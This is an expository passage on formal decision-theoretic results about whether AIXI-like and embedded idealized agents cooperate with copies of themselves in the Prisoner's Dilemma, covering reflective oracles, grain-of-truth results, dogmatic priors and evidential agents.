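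Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), built games around the same blind spot. In one of them, a robot and its partner get 2 points each for cooperating. The robot can get 3 by exploiting its partner, but only after a long computation that heats up its hardware. The partner detects the heat and defects, which leaves both with 1. AIXI-tl runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so it always heats up and gets 1, even if it intends to cooperate.

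Soares's general point was that an agent's program affects the world other than through its output channel, and that AIXI-tl ignores these effects. A copy's move is one such effect. But the heating game is easier to criticize as cherry-picked than the 2003 challenge, because the robot's payoff depends on how it thinks as well as on what it does.

### Whether a self-model would be enough

AIXI's defenders had a reasonable answer to much of this. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reads AIXI-tl's transistors one by one and sends the results to its input, so that AIXI-tl can learn how its hardware relates to its behavior. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* proposed putting several AIXI-tls in a room with cameras, mirrors and access to each other's inputs. After some years, the simplest explanation for everything one of them had seen might be that the same kind of process computes them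 all. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Hutter said Hutter held a similar view, that an agent that watches itself through its own camera as it acts will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its actions.

Another reader objected that a full model of AIXI-tl exceeds AIXI-tl's own limits, though the tiny copying program would be enough for this game. It is harder to determine what the agent would do with an accurate model of itself.

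An argument Dai made about bodily damage helps to answer it. Any environment program that affects AIXI's choice has to insert the agent's action somewhere in the world it models. Suppose AIXI has learned that its moves come from one of two identical machines in a laboratory, and that it has an accurate simulation of both. If the program lets the simulation determine both moves and ignores the action, every action earns the same reward, so the program has no influence on the choice. If the program replaces one machine's simulated move with the action and leaves the other unchanged, defecting scores higher, but if it replaces both moves, cooperating scores higher.

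More experience would not help AIXI choose between a program that overrides one machine and a program that overrides both. The simulation correctly predicts what the copy does in every round, including any round in which both machines try something new, so the two programs make the same predictions about everything that actually happens and differ only on actions the agent does not take. Their relative weight therefore stays at its value in the universal prior. An instruction to override every machine of a certain design might be shorter or longer than one that singles out a particular machine, depending on the programming language.

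AIXI could thus learn the facts in the descriptive half of the Golden Law from a self-model and still defect. The self-model could even make matters worse. A single experiment can refute a crude rival hypothesis, such as that the other player always defects, whereas no experiment refutes an accurate simulation of the copy with only the agent's own move overridden, and an agent using that simulation defects each time.

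## Formal results on agents that face their copies, 2015 to 2025

Yudkowsky argued in 2003 that AIXI-tl cannot represent a copy of itself and that it chooses by the wrong rule. An agent could have either fault without the other. From 2015 on, researchers developed a way to let an AIXI-like agent represent its copy, but that agent still defected.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who use Bayes's rule to learn about each other in an infinitely repeated game. They proved that such players come to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. This condition, known as a grain of truth, is hard to meet when the other players are learners too.

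*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate up to some round, possibly forever, but will defect permanently once anyone defects. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the possible rounds, its own best plan has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth.

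Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. If it is added to the list of strategies, the best response to the list is no longer on it, so a player who expects a listed strategy is wrong about any opponent who reasons the same way. Adding the missing strategy changes both players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again be missing from the list.

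AIXI has this problem too, because none of its hypotheses describes a world containing another AIXI. Its predictions about the other agent therefore aren't guaranteed to become accurate. Enlarging the set of hypotheses doesn't help by itself, because an agent that plans over a larger set is usually harder to compute.

The objection that the agent cannot represent its copy is therefore literally true of AIXI. AIXI-tl's copy is computable but too slow for any candidate program to run, so in its case the objection is about limited resources.

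### Reflective oracles

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine both players as programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's source code. The first program runs the second to predict its choice. But the second starts by running the first, which starts by running the second, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

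There is also no correct prediction for them to find. If the first program were certain to choose heads, the second would choose tails, and the first would foresee this and choose tails too. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts would not solve the problem, because the players would then use the device themselves, and it gives no answers about programs that do.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use it. A query consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that $M$ outputs 1 is above $p$, and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

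The oracle avoids contradictions by randomizing its answers. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and both answers are allowed. In Matching Pennies, the two programs likewise choose heads with probability one half.

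Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues supplied a construction. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and searches for approximate answers to the first $k$ of them, for larger and larger $k$. It checks the answers by running the programs for $k$ steps, and backtracks when it cannot extend them consistently. The answers eventually settle, so the oracle, unlike AIXI, is limit-computable. This means that a program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close it has come.

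Leike and colleagues then replaced AIXI's hypotheses with all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. They proved that the best policy for an agent with these hypotheses is also computable with the oracle. Such an agent therefore gives positive weight to a world containing another, equally powerful agent of the same kind.

However, all the agents have to use the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players. It is easier to accept for two copies of one program, which could plausibly consult the same oracle.

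### Why the agents still defect

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano designed agents that use the oracle to follow causal decision theory. To evaluate an action, such an agent considers a simulation of the world in which that action replaces its own output, while everything else, including the other players' programs, runs as usual. Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be the expected utilities of its two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes to the oracle an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

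$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle can randomize and either choice is optimal.

Suppose action 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, and the usual points are divided by 5 to fit the scale. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, defecting is better by $(1+p)/5$, so the auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability $(6+p)/10$. This is at least 0.6 whatever the copy does, so the oracle must answer yes, and both the agent and its copy defect. Each gets 1 point before scaling, even though its model of the world includes the other's complete program.

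By a general theorem, the choices of such agents always form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect.

The agent defects because its simulation replaces only its own machine's output with the action under consideration. If the simulation replaced both machines' outputs, cooperating would be worth 3/5 and defecting 1/5, so the auxiliary program would output 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle would then answer no, and both agents would cooperate. AIXI with an accurate self-model faces the same choice between replacing one output and replacing both, and an oracle that supplies correct facts about programs does not settle it.

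Other results cover agents that learn over time. Wyeth and colleagues proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game, who know their own payoffs and see all the moves, eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. Leike and colleagues had already said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to agents with the new hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved this part.

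Mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. Suppose a point in the next round is worth $\gamma$ times a point now, and each player threatens to defect forever after any defection. Cooperating throughout is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting at once is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if $\gamma$ is at least one half. The theorem does not determine whether the players reach this equilibrium or one in which they always defect. This cooperation also depends on the threat of retaliation, which works between players that are not copies of each other too, and it disappears when the players care only about the current round.

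### How a bad prior can make defection permanent

A Bayesian agent that has to learn the payoffs may keep a poor habit forever, even if its prior contains a grain of truth. Jan Leike and Hutter had shown why in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed a "dogmatic prior", under which any departure from a certain policy will very probably end all reward forever. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior of this kind that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so stays above a small fixed level. Because the agent never departs from the policy, it never discovers that departing would be harmless.

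Leike and colleagues applied this to repeated Matching Pennies between two agents who do not know the game. One agent keeps playing heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by adjusting to the other's pattern, but with suitable dogmatic priors neither ever adjusts.

The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two copies have always defected and $n$ rounds remain. Each gives weight $h$ to the hypothesis that cooperating even once will end all reward, and the remaining weight to the copying hypothesis. Continuing to defect brings $n$ points, while cooperating brings an expected $3n(1-h)$. Cooperating is better only if $h$ is below 2/3, however many rounds remain. A long future would make cooperation worth trying if a failed attempt lost only one point, but here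 it loses the reward from every remaining round, so the possible loss grows along with the possible gain.

AIXI can therefore remain in mutual defection permanently if its prior is dogmatic enough and defecting keeps bringing a steady reward. How likely this is depends on the programming language that defines the prior. The theorem shows that a universal prior can be this dogmatic, but it does not show that natural choices of programming language produce such priors.

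Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again, so it tries actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid forever. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at the start. These agents can be limit-computable.

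Thompson sampling removes one obstacle to cooperation between copies, but it also removes an advantage they have, which is that their moves always match. If two copies sample independently, they will sometimes make different moves, and this refutes the hypothesis that the other agent always makes the same move.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behavior from its past actions and uses the prediction instead of searching fully through future plans. To argue that it comes to behave like AIXI, they assumed that its actual policy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that satisfies this assumption.

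An agent's ability to predict itself is not enough to make it cooperate with its copy. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, where it places the copy. It can learn about its policy from its own move, but it learns nothing new about the copy, so it has the same reason to defect as AIXI.

Joint AIXI, the evidential variant that Wyeth and Hutter studied, treats its own move as evidence about its copy's, because a single universal distribution covers both its actions and its percepts. If most of the weight is on programs in which both machines make the same move, joint AIXI expects its copy to cooperate when it considers cooperating itself. It would cooperate if, for each move it considered, it gave its copy more than a 5/7 chance of making the same move, which is the threshold under evidential decision theory. But Wyeth and Hutter did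 not analyze the Prisoner's Dilemma or prove that the universal distribution gives matching moves this much weight.

They did prove a result about learning that raises a doubt about this agent. Their test environment returns the agent's latest action as its reward, much as the copying hypothesis returns the agent's move as the other player's. AIXI's predictor learns this rule whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI's predictor can fail if an adversary chooses the actions, which must form an uncomputable sequence. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards then falls toward zero.

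Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 at every step fixes the problem, and the agent can then learn any deterministic environment of the type considered. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that causes the problem. The failure therefore does not show that joint AIXI would misjudge a real copy, but it leaves the agent without AIXI's learning guarantees.

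### Embedded agents and the weight on identical copies

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, give conditions under which identical agents cooperate. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and any other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts, and chooses actions by the evidential rule.

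Meulemans and colleagues preferred evidential reasoning to the causal rule partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate. They left out functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory, because it is hard to formalize in their setting. The usual objections to evidential reasoning, such as the chewing-gum case, may therefore apply to their agents.

If the agent's policy and its environment are independent under the prior, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In repeated games, such agents still approach a Nash equilibrium when they satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Cooperation in a single game requires a prior that connects the agent's behavior with that of others.

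Meulemans and colleagues worked out one such case, in which two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each agent cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build trust or experiment. Each gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3, and the other player gets 0. Each agent gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that both players have the same policy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the two policies are independent draws from the same distribution.

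Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds if the other player did too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the hypothesis of identical policies needs only one policy to have behaved this way, while the rival hypothesis needs two. The probability that the players are identical is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k}$$

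With these payoffs, cooperating is better when this probability is above one half, that is, when $\alpha > m_k/(1+m_k)$. Since $m_0 = 1$, agents with $\alpha$ above one half cooperate from the first round.

Agents with a smaller $\alpha$ may start by defecting and switch later. Suppose a tenth of the policies always defect against a defector, and in each round half of the other remaining policies cooperate and are ruled out. An agent with $\alpha = 0.2$ defects for three rounds and then cooperates forever. An agent with $\alpha = 0.05$ defects forever, because the policies that always defect are never ruled out and so the threshold for cooperating never falls below 1/11. Agents can therefore still get trapped in mutual defection if their belief in identical copies is too weak.

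This agent can cooperate without believing that the other player reads and returns its move. Within each universe, neither move causes the other, but the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the policy they share. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. This is close to the Golden Law, although it comes from updating beliefs rather than from a separate rule about similar processes.

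An agent that is certain it will not cooperate gives cooperating a probability of zero, so it cannot calculate what cooperating would be evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every possible history to have positive probability, and define the case of certainty as a limit.

Meulemans and colleagues use a one-shot example to illustrate what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to mutual cooperation and $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking toward zero. However small $\varepsilon$ becomes, the agent expects its copy to defect if it defects itself. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate, and the outcome matches their beliefs.

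The example shows that cooperation can be rational for such agents, but not that they will always reach it. Agents that always cooperate cannot test their belief that a copy would defect if they did. An agent that expected its copy to cooperate regardless would defect. Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents satisfying their conditions approach subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games, but permanent defection by agents with a small $\alpha$ is also such an equilibrium.

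They argue that simplicity favors a large $\alpha$. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two different agents takes about 2,000, while describing two identical ones takes a little over 1,000. They also prove that a universal prior over universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, but it may not be informative enough to meet the threshold for cooperation. The argument from description length is also weaker when the rival always defects, because such a player takes very few bits to describe.

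Meulemans and colleagues use either reflective oracles or a related device of their own so that an agent's hypotheses can include other agents of equal power. These agents, like AIXI and joint AIXI, are idealizations, and none of these theorems is about AIXI-tl. Giving AIXI-tl more time or longer programs would not turn it into an embedded agent, because Hutter's proof requirement would still tie its estimates to environment programs that take the action as an outside input. An evidential version of AIXI-tl would need a requirement that instead limits the estimate to the reward expected given that the agent takes the action.
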